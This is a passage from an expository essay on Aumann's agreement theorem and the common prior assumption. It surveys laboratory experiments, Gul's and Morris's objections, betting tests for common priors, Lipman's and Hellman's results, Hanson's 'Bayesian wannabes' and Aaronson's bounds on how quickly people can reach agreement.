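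A second set of decisions tested overconfidence less directly. The accuracy of a person's clue now depended on their own puzzle score, from 50% for someone who solved none to 92% for someone who solved all six. People decided whether to swap before attempting the puzzles. When the clues on display conflicted, the share who agreed to swap on their own clue rose from 32% to 50%, as one would expect if people overrated themselves. Many did, since 40% predicted that they would beat the other person and only 22% predicted the reverse. But people who rated themselves more highly relative to the other person didn't increase the weight they gave their own clue noticeably more than others did. Magnani and Oprea conclude that people pay more attention to a clue when it depends on their own skill, whether or not they think they are more skilful. But they measured confidence with only two whole-number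 predictions per person, which could hide a weak effect.

Most people in this experiment didn't make the inference on their own, even though they faced about the simplest trade to which a no-trade theorem applies. The experiment can't show whether experience would have helped, because nobody learned the result of any swap until the end.

### Do people believe the announced probabilities?

All these experiments assume that people adopt the probabilities they are given. Fang, Carp and Shapira (2011), in *Prior Divergence*, tested this assumption with 79 business students and a standard problem about buying a company. The company is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owner, who knows the exact value. It is worth 50% more to the buyer, who has to make one offer without knowing the value.

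If all values are equally likely, the best offer is zero. The owner will accept $60 only if the company is worth $60 or less to him, which makes it worth $30 on average. It is worth $45 to the buyer, who loses $15. By the same calculation, the buyer loses on average a quarter of any offer the owner accepts.

Fang and colleagues told 34 of the students that all values were equally likely and told the other 45 nothing about the probabilities. They then asked everyone to assign a probability to each $10 range. Only 47% of the students who had been told gave equal probabilities, compared with 36% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So people don't always adopt a probability that an experimenter announces, and some of their bad offers may not be due to bad reasoning.

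Fang and colleagues go further and argue that the students' own priors account for most of their offers, which averaged about $57. As evidence, they calculated an "implied optimal" offer for each student. They took the student's stated probabilities, discarded all values above the student's actual offer, and multiplied the average of the remaining values by 1.5. The correlation between these figures and the actual offers was 0.81.

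Much of that correlation comes from the calculation itself. For a student who thinks all values are equally likely, the "implied optimal" offer is always about three quarters of the actual offer, even if the student chose that offer at random. It is $30 for an offer of $40 and $60 for an offer of $80. The truly optimal offer for this student is zero in both cases.

The 32 students who did give equal probabilities provide a better test. They offered $57.88 on average, slightly more than the group as a whole, so a different prior can't explain why they overpaid. Different priors could justify some of the other students' offers. The 15 students who thought high values more likely offered, on average, slightly less than the company's expected value to them if the owner accepted, calculated from their own probabilities.

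The problem is less serious for the experiments on trade. In Magnani and Oprea's experiment, the same people made all the decisions in the table, so their prior beliefs about the colours were the same in every row. An unusual prior can't explain why half of those willing to swap changed their minds when they saw a clue they could have inferred.

Carrillo and Palfrey's prediction doesn't depend on a common prior. Suppose some buyers and sellers would agree on a price of 50. Take the buyer with the lowest number among them and the seller with the highest. The buyer expects to gain, so the asset must be worth more than 50 in his best case, which is meeting this seller. The seller also expects to gain, so the asset must be worth less than 50 in her best case, which is meeting this buyer. Both can't be true, because the two cases are the same meeting. This reasoning doesn't depend on how likely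 each number is, so the students could have held any beliefs about that and still have had no good reason to trade, provided they correctly anticipated which numbers would lead others to accept.

The urn experiment falls in between. After the first private draw, about 80% of the students bet equally on the two groups, as the announced probabilities required. The rest may have made a mistake or doubted that the experimenters chose the urn at random. But even someone with an unusual prior about the urns should learn from what five other people have seen, and the students who bet unequally almost completely ignored the others.

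## The dispute over the common prior (from 1995)

People outside the laboratory are not given a prior, so economists have usually just assumed that everyone starts with the same one. Aumann wrote in 1987 that nearly all the economic literature on private information relied on this assumption, including work on auctions, insurance and bankruptcy, and that citing the relevant papers would "make our references longer than our text". Hellman (2007), in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, quotes the passage and adds that it was still true twenty years later. By then some critics had argued that the assumption was false, and others doubted that it meant anything.

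### The case for a common prior

The main argument for a common prior, which Aumann took from Harsanyi, is that if Ann and Bob had exactly the same information, nothing either of them knew could explain a difference in their probabilities.

Another argument for the common prior is that it makes economists' explanations easier to check. Suppose Bob buys a share from Ann for $60. If priors can be anything, an economist can explain the sale by saying that Bob started out more optimistic, and could explain the opposite sale by saying that Ann did. With a common prior, the economist has to find some other cause that others can check, such as a need for cash or a mistake. The economist Larry Samuelson wrote in 2004 that different priors give modelers enough freedom to generate "virtually any outcome". This is a reason for economists to prefer models with a common prior, but it isn't evidence that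 people have one.

### Tastes and probabilities

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists had accepted personal tastes but not personal probabilities. Economists don't ask why Ann prefers tea and Bob prefers coffee, but they attribute any difference in probabilities to different information. Yet Savage's theory derives both tastes and probabilities from each person's own choices.

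The complaint about excessive freedom doesn't justify treating probabilities and tastes differently, because an economist who can choose any tastes for Ann and Bob can also explain any sale. A better justification is that Bob's probability of rain may give Ann information about the weather, whereas his liking for coffee gives her none about whether she will enjoy it. Ann therefore has a reason to ask why Bob's probability differs from hers, but that doesn't prove that they started with the same one.

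*Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that modelers also usually make two assumptions that go beyond Savage's theory. They assume that people agree on how likely each outcome is once the underlying facts are given, and that people share a common prior. The first assumption is much easier to accept. Ann and Bob can agree that a coin with a 70% bias towards heads will land heads 70% of the time, and still have quite different opinions about whether this coin has that bias.

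Morris thought the most compelling objection to a common prior was that it leads to the absurd conclusion that people could never publicly disagree about anything. Public disagreement "among apparently rational individuals" seems common, so an assumption that rules it out will fail to explain important features of the world.

Lederman, who quotes this argument, answers that the false assumption may instead be one of Aumann's four unstated premises. Lederman adds that the argument, if sound, would also apply to scientists with the same training. Even people who think that priors are personal often suppose that such scientists will finish their studies with the same prior for questions in their field. These scientists also disagree openly, so we would have to conclude either that some of them are irrational or that the same training left them with different priors.

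### What would a prior describe?

In 1987, Aumann had used the common prior to defend correlated equilibrium, a central idea in game theory. In such an equilibrium, each player receives a private signal and does what is best given what the signal suggests about the others, as drivers do at traffic lights. Aumann argued that people who share a prior and whose rationality is common knowledge will play a correlated equilibrium, and that for anyone with a Bayesian view of the world this was "an unavoidable consequence". Hédoin (2016) notes in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* that the claim depends on the common prior.

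The economist Faruk Gul objected in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998) that the model has two possible readings, which he called the hierarchy representation and the prior interpretation, and that neither supports the claim.

In the hierarchy representation, a modeler starts with what Ann and Bob believe now, including what each believes about the other's beliefs. The game theorists Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 how to construct a set of states from any such description. Only one of these states is actual. For example, Ann may know that she read the newspaper, but if Bob isn't sure, the model includes a state in which she didn't. A prior would have to describe what Ann thought before she could rule out any of the states, and there may never have been such a time. Gul concluded that on this reading the prior stage is "meaningless", so nobody knows what accepting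 a common prior would mean.

In the prior interpretation, people actually start with probabilities for all the states. This gives the assumption a clear meaning, but Gul considered the reading distinctly un-Bayesian. The states describe what every player does, so Ann would need to assign probabilities to her own actions. It is also unclear why everyone should start with the same probabilities.

The objection is weak for a card game, where the players all have the same information until somebody deals. It is much stronger for ordinary disputes, because people have had different experiences since birth. Hellman reports the complaint that there was never a "primeval moment" at which everyone knew the same things.

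Aumann replied in the same journal issue. According to Hanson (2006), Aumann argued that common knowledge of rationality implies a common prior, because rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs. Hanson notes that Morris and Gul did not find such reasoning compelling.

In Aumann's view, a prior can describe what a person ought to think if she lacked the information that others lack, even if there was never a time when she lacked it. I think this answers Morris better than it answers Gul, because it gives a reason for priors to be equal but still relies on an imaginary person. It isn't obvious what Ann would think about the economy if she had never learned anything that Bob hasn't.

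### A test that uses only present beliefs

A different answer to Gul avoids the imaginary person. Several economists proved independently in the 1990s that one can tell from people's present beliefs whether a common prior could have produced them. In a finite model, the test is whether there is a bet with two properties:

- The amounts that people win and lose add up to zero in every state.
- It is common knowledge that everyone expects to gain.

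If there is no such bet, the beliefs have a common prior, and if there is one, they don't. Hellman (2013), in *Almost Common Priors*, credits the proof to Morris and to Yossi Feinberg, with a version for two people by Giacomo Bonanno and Klaus Nehring, and considers Samet's proof the easiest to follow. (The test as stated here is for a model in which every state is reachable from every other, and everyone gives some probability to each state in their own cell.)

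The no-trade argument of Geanakoplos and Sebenius already shows that a common prior excludes such a bet. The new result is the converse, that such a bet exists whenever there is no common prior. Ann's present beliefs fit many priors, because they determine the probabilities within each of her cells but not the probability of each cell. If we treat each prior as a point in space, with one coordinate for each state, her possible priors form a shape without dents, and so do Bob's. If the two shapes share no point, Ann and Bob have no common prior, and a flat surface can separate the shapes. The equation of that surface gives each state a number, and those numbers, after a suitable adjustment, are the payments in a bet that both people expect to win.

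### A disagreement that no single event reveals

Bonanno and Nehring's *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (1996) illustrates the test with an example of Gul's. Ann knows whether it is raining and Bob doesn't. His probability of rain is either 0.4 or 0.5, and Ann thinks these equally likely whether or not it is raining. All of this is common knowledge. The four states are R4, R5, D4 and D5, where the letter stands for rain or dry weather and the digit for Bob's probability of rain.

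| State | Ann's probability for it, given her cell | Bob's probability for it, given his cell | Bob pays Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | $115 |
| R5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −$105 |
| D4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −$85 |
| D5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $95 |

Ann's cells are {R4, R5} and {D4, D5}, and Bob's are {R4, D4} and {R5, D5}. To fit Ann's beliefs, a common prior would have to make R4 as likely as R5, and D4 as likely as D5. To fit Bob's beliefs when his probability is 0.5, it would also have to make R5 as likely as D5, so all four states would be equally likely. But when Bob's probability is 0.4, he thinks R4 is only two thirds as likely as D4, so no common prior exists.

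Aumann's theorem can't be used to detect this, because both posteriors are common knowledge only for the certain event and the impossible event. Any other event must contain one state from each of Ann's cells for her posterior to be the same in both. There are four such events, and Bob's posterior varies across his cells for all of them. For {R4, D5}, for example, Ann's posterior is always 0.5, but Bob's is 0.4 or 0.5 depending on his cell.

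The payments in the last column do reveal it. If it is raining, Ann expects to gain half of $115 minus half of $105, which is $5. If it is dry, she expects half of $95 minus half of $85, again $5. Bob also expects to gain $5 in either of his cells. So it is common knowledge that both expect to gain, and neither learns anything from the other's acceptance. (The payments are a scaled-up version of a quantity that Bonanno and Nehring constructed, for which Ann's expected value is always 0.11 and Bob's is always 0.12.)

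The bet depends partly on what Bob thinks, but he has no reason to lie about it. If he claimed his probability was 0.5 when it was 0.4, or the reverse, he would expect to lose $15. But a bookmaker is unlikely to offer such a strange contract, so people can lack a common prior without ever coming across the bet that would prove it.

A condition on single events misses a lot because posteriors are seldom common knowledge. Lehrer and Samet (2011), in *Agreeing to agree*, asked for which events two people with a common prior could have common knowledge of equal posteriors strictly between 0 and 1. In a finite model, this is possible only if in some state it is common knowledge that neither person knows whether the event has occurred. Suppose two firms each know only whether they made a profit themselves. They could have common knowledge of their posteriors for "both did equally well", but not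 for "the first made a loss and the second a profit", because the first firm would know this was false whenever it made a profit. In Gul's example, Ann always knows whether it is raining, so the condition fails for rain.

Samet (1996), in *Common Priors and Markov Chains*, also gives a test for a common prior that doesn't involve bets. One person states his expectation of some quantity, the other states what she expects him to have said, and so on. The series always settles on a value that is common knowledge. There is a common prior exactly when, for every quantity, the series settles on the same value whoever starts.

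For the event R4, Bob's probability is 0.4 in one of his cells and 0 in the other, so Ann expects it to be 0.2, and the series stays there. If the series starts with Ann instead, her probability is 0.5 or 0. Bob then expects it to be 0.2 or 0.25, depending on his cell, and Ann expects his expectation to be 0.225, where this series ends. With a common prior, both series would have ended at the prior probability of R4, because taking an expectation never changes the average under that prior. The economist Klaus Nehring called this test "epistemically somewhat opaque", since in the limit it is hard to see who is expecting what.

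### What the test settles

Bonanno and Nehring offer the betting test as a reply to Gul. If Ann's and Bob's complete beliefs are common knowledge, they have a common prior only if those beliefs are identical. Bonanno and Nehring propose that, where people are unsure of each other's beliefs, a common prior means equality in every aspect of belief that is common knowledge, including expected values. They treat agreement as the definition of a common prior rather than as a surprising consequence of one, as Aumann did, so nobody has to imagine a time before anyone had any information.

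Bonanno and Nehring's definition allows for mistakes. In one example, a game theorist knows how to spell "Harsanyi". A second person is certain of a wrong spelling and certain that the two of them commonly believe it. These beliefs satisfy the definition because the two people don't commonly believe that they disagree. But the only suitable prior gives the actual state a probability of zero. For results such as Aumann's on correlated equilibrium, they therefore add the assumptions that nobody is mistaken and that everybody commonly believes this.

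We can also infer little about the past from a common prior in this sense. Hellman (2013) imagines eight states and two people who start with different priors.

| States | First person's prior for each | Second person's prior for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1/9 | 1/16 |
| 5 and 6 | 1/9 | 3/16 |
| 7 and 8 | 1/6 | 3/16 |

At first they could bet on whether the state is 4 or lower, because the first person gives this a probability of 4/9 and the second 1/4. Then the first person learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8}, and the second learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or {5, 6, 7, 8}. Each now considers all the states they have not ruled out equally likely. A prior that gave every state 1/8 would have produced the same beliefs, so Aumann's theorem applies to them from then on, even though they started with different priors.

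The test therefore answers the objection that a common prior is meaningless, but it gives no reason to think that people have one. It even weakens the link with Aumann's justification. He wanted differences in belief to come only from differences in information, but the two people in Hellman's example pass the test even though their beliefs differed partly for another reason.

### What finite levels of belief reveal

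The betting test requires common knowledge. Lipman (2003) showed in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* that one can learn almost nothing about whether people share a prior from their beliefs about each other's beliefs, up to any finite level.

In his example, Ann owns an asset worth either $1 or $2, and neither she nor Bob has any private information. Ann gives $1 a probability of 2/3 and Bob gives it 1/3, so she values the asset at $1.33 and he values it at $1.67. It is common knowledge that both expect to gain from a sale at $1.50, so they can't have a common prior.

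Suppose instead that Ann and Bob have a common prior. Somebody draws one of eight equally likely tickets. The asset is worth $1 if the ticket is L1, L2, L3 or L4, and $2 if it is H1, H2, H3 or H4. Ann and Bob each receive partial information about the ticket.

| Ann's cells | Her probability of $1 | Bob's cells | His probability of $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {L1, L2, H1} | 2/3 | {L1, H1, H2} | 1/3 |
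| {L3, L4, H2} | 2/3 | {L2, H3, H4} | 1/3 |
| {H3, H4} | 0 | {L3, L4} | 1 |

If the ticket is L1, Ann's probability is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3, as before, and each knows the other's. The difference is that Ann doesn't know that Bob knows her probability. She can't rule out L2, and if the ticket were L2, Bob couldn't rule out H3, where her probability would be 0.

Each time the number of tickets doubles, Ann's and Bob's beliefs match those in the original example for one more level. With 2,048 tickets, they match through ten levels. Lipman proved that a model with a common prior can match any finite model in this way, through any finite number of levels, as long as the people's priors in the finite model give positive probability to the same states. This condition rules out cases such as Ann being certain both that it will rain and that Bob is certain it won't, which no common prior could produce.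 For models with a countably infinite set of states, Lipman (2010) found one further restriction on finite levels, which he named tail consistency.

This affects Morris's reductio. Suppose somebody questioned two scientists about their opinions, their opinions of each other's opinions, and so on for ten rounds. With that one exception, any answers they gave would be compatible with a common prior. A defender of the common prior can therefore accept any disagreement we observe and deny only that it is common knowledge. Lipman concludes that giving up the common prior is almost the same as giving up common knowledge. He regards the two familiar ways around the no-trade theorem, different priors and merely mutual knowledge, as the same result.

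### How rare common priors are

Lipman's theorem seems to make common priors plentiful, since beliefs with a common prior can come as close as we like to any beliefs that meet his condition. In *How common are common priors?* (2012), Hellman and Samet seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They keep the states and partitions fixed and vary only the probabilities that people assign within each cell of their partitions.

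In Gul's example, as is usually the case, no common prior fits both people's beliefs. Ann's beliefs make R5 as likely as R4, Bob's make D5 as likely as R5, Ann's make D4 as likely as D5, and Bob's make R4 two thirds as likely as D4. R4 would therefore have to be two thirds as likely as itself. A common prior exists only if we change Bob's 0.4 to exactly 0.5, and even 0.499 leads to a contradiction.

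When partitions form loops like this, beliefs with a common prior are "nowhere dense". An arbitrarily small change can destroy a common prior, but if the beliefs don't have one, a small enough change won't create it. Without loops, all beliefs have a common prior. For two people whose partitions connect all the states, there are no such loops if the total number of cells is one more than the number of states. Gul's example has four states and four cells, one cell too few. If Ann also learned Bob's opinion whenever it rained, there would be five cells and a common prior would exist, with probability 2/11 for R4 and 3/11 for each of the other states.

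In Harsanyi's models, every combination of the players' possible private information counts as a state, so loops are unavoidable and common priors are always rare. Hellman and Samet's result doesn't contradict Lipman's, because Lipman adds new states and compares beliefs only up to a finite level. Lipman warns that this way of measuring closeness has drawbacks. In the electronic mail game, for example, people can act very differently with fifty levels of mutual knowledge than with common knowledge.

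In his 2007 paper, Hellman suggested that no-trade theorems may fail to describe real markets simply because common priors are rare. The mathematics alone doesn't establish this. Equal answers are also rare among all the pairs of answers two people could give to a long sum, yet people who add correctly always give equal answers. Similarly, if rationality requires a common prior, its rarity among the possible combinations of priors is no evidence against it. But if priors are as personal as tastes, an exact match would be very unlikely.

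### Priors that are merely close

Exactly matching priors may be too much to expect, so we need to know what happens when priors are nearly the same. Hellman (2013) uses people's present beliefs to define the distance between their priors. For two people, the definition uses the closest pair of priors, one for each person, that fit those beliefs. The "prior distance" δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that these two priors give to any event.

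In Gul's example, the closest priors are these:

| | R4 | R5 | D4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's | 5/22 | 5/22 | 6/22 | 6/22 |
| Bob's | 4/22 | 6/22 | 6/22 | 6/22 |

They differ most about R4 and R5, by 1/22 in each case, so δ is 1/22, or about 0.045.

Hellman proved that if two people's posteriors for an event are common knowledge, the posteriors can differ by at most δ. When δ is zero, this is Aumann's theorem. Similarly, if a bet's payments vary by at most $2 from state to state, it can't be common knowledge that each person expects to gain more than δ dollars. The payments in Gul's example vary by $220, from −$105 to $115. That is 110 times as much, and δ is 1/22, so the limit is $5. Ann and Bob each expected to gain $5, so no bet of this size could have given both of them a higher expected gain.

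This is Hellman's answer to the complaint that different priors can generate virtually any outcome. If δ is below one in a billion, people who want to gain more than a few cents each from such a bet may have to stake billions of dollars. Few people have that much money, and most would dislike the risk. But the answer works only if a modeler has reason to think that δ is small, because δ can otherwise be anything up to 1.

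Hellman also shows that δ can only fall as people learn to distinguish more states, and that after enough such learning they must have a common prior. In Gul's example, it was enough for Ann to learn Bob's opinion on rainy days. Hellman therefore suggests that some models could start after people have learned this much, which may be easier to accept than a common prior from the beginning. But the result is partly trivial, since people who know the exact state have nothing left to disagree about. It also doesn't help if Ann and Bob put the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.7 and 0.3 and can learn nothing more today.

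It also isn't enough for people's original priors to be close. Suppose Ann and Bob both think an experiment has a 0.999 probability of producing the usual result. If it didn't, Ann would be certain that the equipment was faulty, and Bob would be certain that it wasn't. Before the experiment, their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.001. If everyone then sees an unusual result, it becomes common knowledge that her probability of a fault is 1 and his is 0. Hellman's bound still holds because δ now depends on their beliefs given the unusual result and has risen to 1.

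## Whether limited reasoning explains disagreement (from 2003)

People might have a common prior and still disagree because they can't work out what it implies. If a state takes n bits to describe, there can be 2ⁿ states, and a perfect Bayesian gives each one a probability and revises those probabilities after every observation. For n = 10,000, the number of states has about 3,000 digits. Nobody can keep track of that many probabilities, so two people who start from the same prior could easily end up with different ones.

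Aumann's model rules out such failures. It represents a fact as a set of states, and a logical truth holds in every state, so everyone knows it. In the model, anyone who knows the rules of chess also knows whether White can force a win. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. Lederman assumes it in his counterexamples because disagreement is more surprising among people who never make a logical mistake.

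With the impossible states that Cowen and Hanson mention, Ann no longer has to know every truth about chess. Until she finds a proof, she can give positive probability both to states in which White can force a win and to states in which White can't. If Bob has the same prior over this larger set of states, the theorem covers their disagreement about chess too. But Ann still has to handle probabilities perfectly, and the larger set gives her even more to calculate.

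### Bayesian wannabes

In *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?*, Hanson (2003) considered people who want to be Bayesians with a common prior but can't do the calculations. He had worked out an earlier version of the argument in his doctoral thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*. Most previous models of limited reasoning had either fixed one way of calculating or given people almost as much computing power as a perfect Bayesian. Some assumed people could know any theorem that a computer could prove in finite time.

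Hanson instead let people make almost any error. A Bayesian wannabe has a prior and an information partition, and for any quantity,

her estimate = the perfect estimate + her error

The perfect estimate is the one a Bayesian with the same prior and information would give. The error can vary across quantities and across her cells. Her estimates can also be inconsistent with each other. For example, her estimates of the cost of each half of a project may not add up to her estimate of the total.

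In one of Hanson's examples, people study the same photographs of a jar and reach different estimates of how many jelly beans it holds. Suppose a perfect reasoner could tell from the photographs that a jar held 500 beans. Someone then tossed two fair coins and added 20 beans for each head. Ann saw the first coin and Bob saw the second.

| | Perfect estimate | Actual estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
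| Ann, if she saw tails | 510 | 550 | +40 |
| Ann, if she saw heads | 530 | 560 | +30 |
| Bob, if he saw tails | 510 | 500 | −10 |
| Bob, if he saw heads | 530 | 520 | −10 |

Ann's estimate is at least 30 beans higher than Bob's however the coins land. If each knows what the other would say in each case, it is common knowledge that hers is higher.

Ann's average error is +35 and Bob's is −10. These averages cover every way the coins could land, so they don't depend on how the coins actually landed.

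Hanson requires wannabes to pass a few easy checks. If Ann thought her estimates were 35 beans too high on average, she could lower them all by 35 and reduce her expected squared error. So she should think that her average error is about zero. She should think this about the cases in which she and Bob openly disagree, because someone can be right on average over all jars and still be too high on average in those cases. She should also be able to follow this argument, given here for exact common knowledge:

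1. Let M be the cell of the meet that contains the true state, and suppose Ann's estimate is at least ε higher than Bob's throughout M.
2. Ann's perfect estimates and Bob's perfect estimates have the same average over M, for the reason Aumann gave. (In the example, both average 520.)
3. The average gap between their actual estimates must therefore come entirely from their errors. Ann's average error minus Bob's is at least ε. (In the example, it is 35 + 10 = 45.)
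4. Ann thinks that her own average error is about zero, so she must think that Bob's is about −ε or lower.
5. Bob thinks that his own average error is about zero. They therefore disagree about his average error by about ε or more.

In the example, Ann must conclude that Bob is at least 30 beans too low on average. Bob thinks he is about right, but he is actually 10 beans too low on average. Neither coin affects this second dispute, because Bob's average error is the same in all four cases.

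The full theorem allows each condition to hold only approximately. If two people nearly agree that they disagree, and nearly agree that they pass the checks, they must also nearly agree that they disagree about an average error, and by a similar amount.

### Disagreements about calculation

Hanson's result shows that if people with a common prior pass the checks and still disagree, they must also disagree about something that private information can't settle. A mixture of private information and ordinary limits on reasoning is therefore not enough to explain their disagreement, though many people had hoped it would be.

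But they can go on disagreeing. In another example from the thesis, two people value a gold coin. They agree on its size and on the price of gold, but they use different approximations of π. If one uses 3.14 and values the coin at $1,000, the other, using 22/7, will value it at $1,000.91. Each knows exactly how the other got the number, and neither has private information. Hanson doubted that leaving such a dispute unresolved was fully rational, but didn't prove that it was irrational.

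The result also doesn't identify the cause of a disagreement. Ann and Bob disagree about the jar because they misjudged the photographs in different ways, and their dispute about Bob's average error is a consequence of that.

"Information" has a narrow meaning here too. A perfect reasoner would learn nothing about Bob's average error from experience, because it is a fixed number that she could calculate. Ann can't calculate it, but watching Bob guess the contents of many jars would give her good evidence about it, just as someone who can't work out the digits of π can look them up. The 2003 paper partly addresses this by showing that the two people must also agree that one of their estimates of the average error would be the same in every state. That estimate can't depend on what its owner has privately seen, but the other person's still can. Some disputes that Hanson classifies as computational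 may therefore depend on information in the ordinary sense of what people have experienced.

### How long the conversation takes

Hanson's result gives wannabes no method for reaching agreement, even when they don't disagree about calculation. Aaronson, a computer scientist, looked for one in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005). He had suspected that people with a common prior disagree because agreement takes too long, but he found that they need surprisingly few messages to agree.

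The result is about approximate agreement. Ann and Bob (ε, δ)-agree on a quantity between 0 and 1 if, under their common prior, the probability that their estimates differ by more than ε is at most δ. Nayebi later borrowed this definition. Aaronson proved that if Ann and Bob take turns announcing their current estimates, they will (ε, δ)-agree after at most 1/(δε²) messages.

He gives the example of the probability that unchecked global warming will raise sea levels by at least 30 centimetres by 2100. He writes that the world would be remarkably different if any two people could talk for an hour and bring their estimates within 1/4 of each other with probability at least 3/4. If the gap ε and the chance of failure δ are both 1/4, the bound is 64 messages. For a gap of 0.1 and a 10% chance of failure, it is 1,000. Halving the gap quadruples the bound, and halving the chance of failure doubles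 it.

The bound doesn't depend on how much Alice and Bob know. The proof starts from Hanson's point that someone who has just announced an estimate should expect the other person's reply to equal it on average. If Bob says there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050 and Alice then says 90%, she should expect his reply to average 90%, not 10% or 15%.

Bob's new estimate is therefore Ann's estimate plus a gap that averages zero whatever number she announced. It follows that

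average of (Bob's new estimate)² = average of (Ann's estimate)² + average of (gap)²

For example, if Ann says 1/2 and Bob is equally likely to reply 0 or 1, the average squared estimate rises from 1/4 to 1/2. That increase of 1/4 equals the squared gap between their estimates. Until they (ε, δ)-agree, the gap is larger than ε with a probability of more than δ, so each message raises the average square by more than δε². The average square can't exceed 1, so they (ε, δ)-agree after at most 1/(δε²) messages. This limit is the same however much they know, because their estimates always stay between 0 and 1.

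A number with unlimited decimal places could carry a lot of information in one message, so Aaronson also considers very short messages. Ann and Bob imagine a third person, Charlie, who has the same prior and hears the whole conversation but has no information of his own. Ann and Bob take turns saying only whether their own estimate is well above Charlie's, well below it or close to it. The limit on the number of messages is still proportional to 1/(δε²), but the guarantee is much weaker because the proof allows up to 3,072/(δε²) messages, which is nearly 200,000 when ε and δ are both 1/4. Aaronson did not try to reduce the constant.

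People who take turns announcing their estimates can be slow to agree. In one of Aaronson's examples, Ann and Bob each hold a list of +1s and −1s, and the quantity they are estimating depends on Ann's first entry, the product of her first and Bob's first, the product of his first and her second, and so on. Ann's announcement reveals her first entry, so Bob can calculate the first product, which moves his estimate away from hers. His reply reveals his first entry, which lets her account for the first product but also calculate the next one, so her estimate moves away from his. Their estimates stay about the same distance apart until they reach the end of the lists, which takes almost 1/ε² messages.

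They could have reached approximate agreement with one short message each. Each person would report the first few entries of the list, with random errors that become more frequent from one entry to the next. Increasing the errors gradually leaves many tiny gaps that mostly cancel, whereas reporting accurately and then stopping would leave a full-sized gap at the last entry.

Aaronson extended the bound to N people who each talk only to their neighbours in a network. They need on the order of N × d²/(δε²) messages, where d is the largest number of steps between any two people. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) gives similar bounds for people who estimate several quantities at once.

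All these guarantees depend on the common prior. If Ann and Bob are in a state that both considered very unlikely, they may need a much longer conversation. To agree exactly, they may have to tell each other everything they know. Aaronson says the people in his theorem enter a conversation expecting to agree. He grants that this is "profoundly unlike" real arguments, in which people rarely expect to convince or be convinced.

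People generally need to exchange far more information to estimate a quantity accurately than to agree on an estimate. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that Aaronson's result left open when the agreed estimate is accurate and when people can do the necessary calculations efficiently.

### The cost of working out each message

A conversation of 64 messages is no use if each message takes a billion years to calculate. To interpret Bob's number, Ann has to keep track of what he would have learned from every earlier announcement in each possible state of the world.

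Aaronson assumes that Ann and Bob can calculate the quantity for any given state and can pick random states from any cell that either of them might have. Ann can then estimate by sampling some states that fit her information. For each of these, she samples some states that Bob would consider possible, then some that she would consider possible in each of those, and so on, with one level for each message.

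Sampling gives only approximate answers. If Ann should say "high" when her estimate is above some threshold, and her exact estimate is extremely close to it, she may need an enormous sample to know what to say. Aaronson solves this by having even perfect Bayesians add a little random noise to the numbers they announce. The noise hides small errors in the calculation and at most doubles the bound on the number of messages.

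He also had to define a serious attempt. Two people who ignore all their evidence and both say 1/3 will agree at once, but only because they happened to pick the same number. So he required the wannabes to imitate Bayesians so well that a referee with unlimited computing power, who knew the true state and had a transcript of the conversation, could hardly tell them from real Bayesians.

His procedure meets this standard, and the number of samples it needs doesn't depend on how much Ann and Bob know. But that number grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). If ε and δ are both 1/2, which is hardly agreement, Ann and Bob need at most 16 noisy messages, but working out what to say takes more than 2^36,864 steps, a number with about 11,000 digits.

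Aaronson gives two reasons not to take this figure as a measure of the real difficulty. Computer scientists often find a hopelessly slow method first and a practical one later, and he expected the exponent to come down. He also gave Ann no way to pick only states that fit what she and Bob have already said. She has to draw a huge number of states at random and keep the few that fit, and real people can probably do better than that.

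These are good reasons to expect a faster method, but they don't supply one. Aaronson concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement. He has shown this convincingly for the number of messages. For the calculations, he has shown that the amount of computation needn't grow with the amount people know, but it is still far more than anyone could do. He also assumes that Ann can already reason well about her own evidence and imagine what Bob's might be, and in a dispute about economics or history those may be the hardest parts.

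However, many of the mistakes people make in the laboratory have little to do with limited computing power. People miss even a single easy inference about what another person's clue must be.

### Does the blame fall on priors?

Aaronson thought his result strengthened Aumann's theorem by "forcing our attention back to the origin of prior differences". If people with a common prior could agree after a reasonable conversation, then people who don't agree may never have had a common prior.

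Lederman quotes this remark and objects that it overlooks the four premises that Aumann left unstated. For example, Evens and Odds share a prior at the actual state, but she says 1/2 and he says 1/3 whatever the roll. If Aaronson's bound applied to them, they would have at least a 90% chance of being within 0.1 of each other at some point in the first 1,000 messages. But the gap always stays at 1/6, because neither learns anything from the other's number. The proof fails for them because Odds would have a different prior at some other states, so his estimates don't average to hers.

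Lederman's objection is logically correct. Aaronson's theorem removes one rival to different priors as an explanation of disagreement, but others remain. The first explanation Aaronson listed in his 2015 talk was that people may be irrational or dishonest, or at least that it isn't common knowledge that they aren't.

Limited reasoning could therefore explain disagreement even if conversations were short and calculations easy, because people who know that others make mistakes can discount a surprising number that someone else reports. But Bob would need serious doubts about Ann's reasoning to justify a large disagreement.

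Cowen and Hanson think that better reasoners disagree no less than others, though we would expect them to disagree less if mistakes were the main cause of disagreement. More intelligent people tend to contradict themselves less often, but people with high IQs seem no less likely to disagree than others. People are also often embarrassed when someone points out that they have contradicted themselves, but hardly anyone is embarrassed by disagreement. Cowen and Hanson also report that people who learn about Aumann's theorem go on disagreeing, including with each other.

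This counts against the idea that people disagree only because they haven't worked out the theory. It is weaker evidence about mistakes in general, because Cowen and Hanson present these points as widely recognized impressions, some of which may be wrong, rather than as measurements. Intelligent people may also have opinions on more subjects, and so have more to disagree about, even if they make fewer mistakes on each.

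### A sound judge with biased advisers

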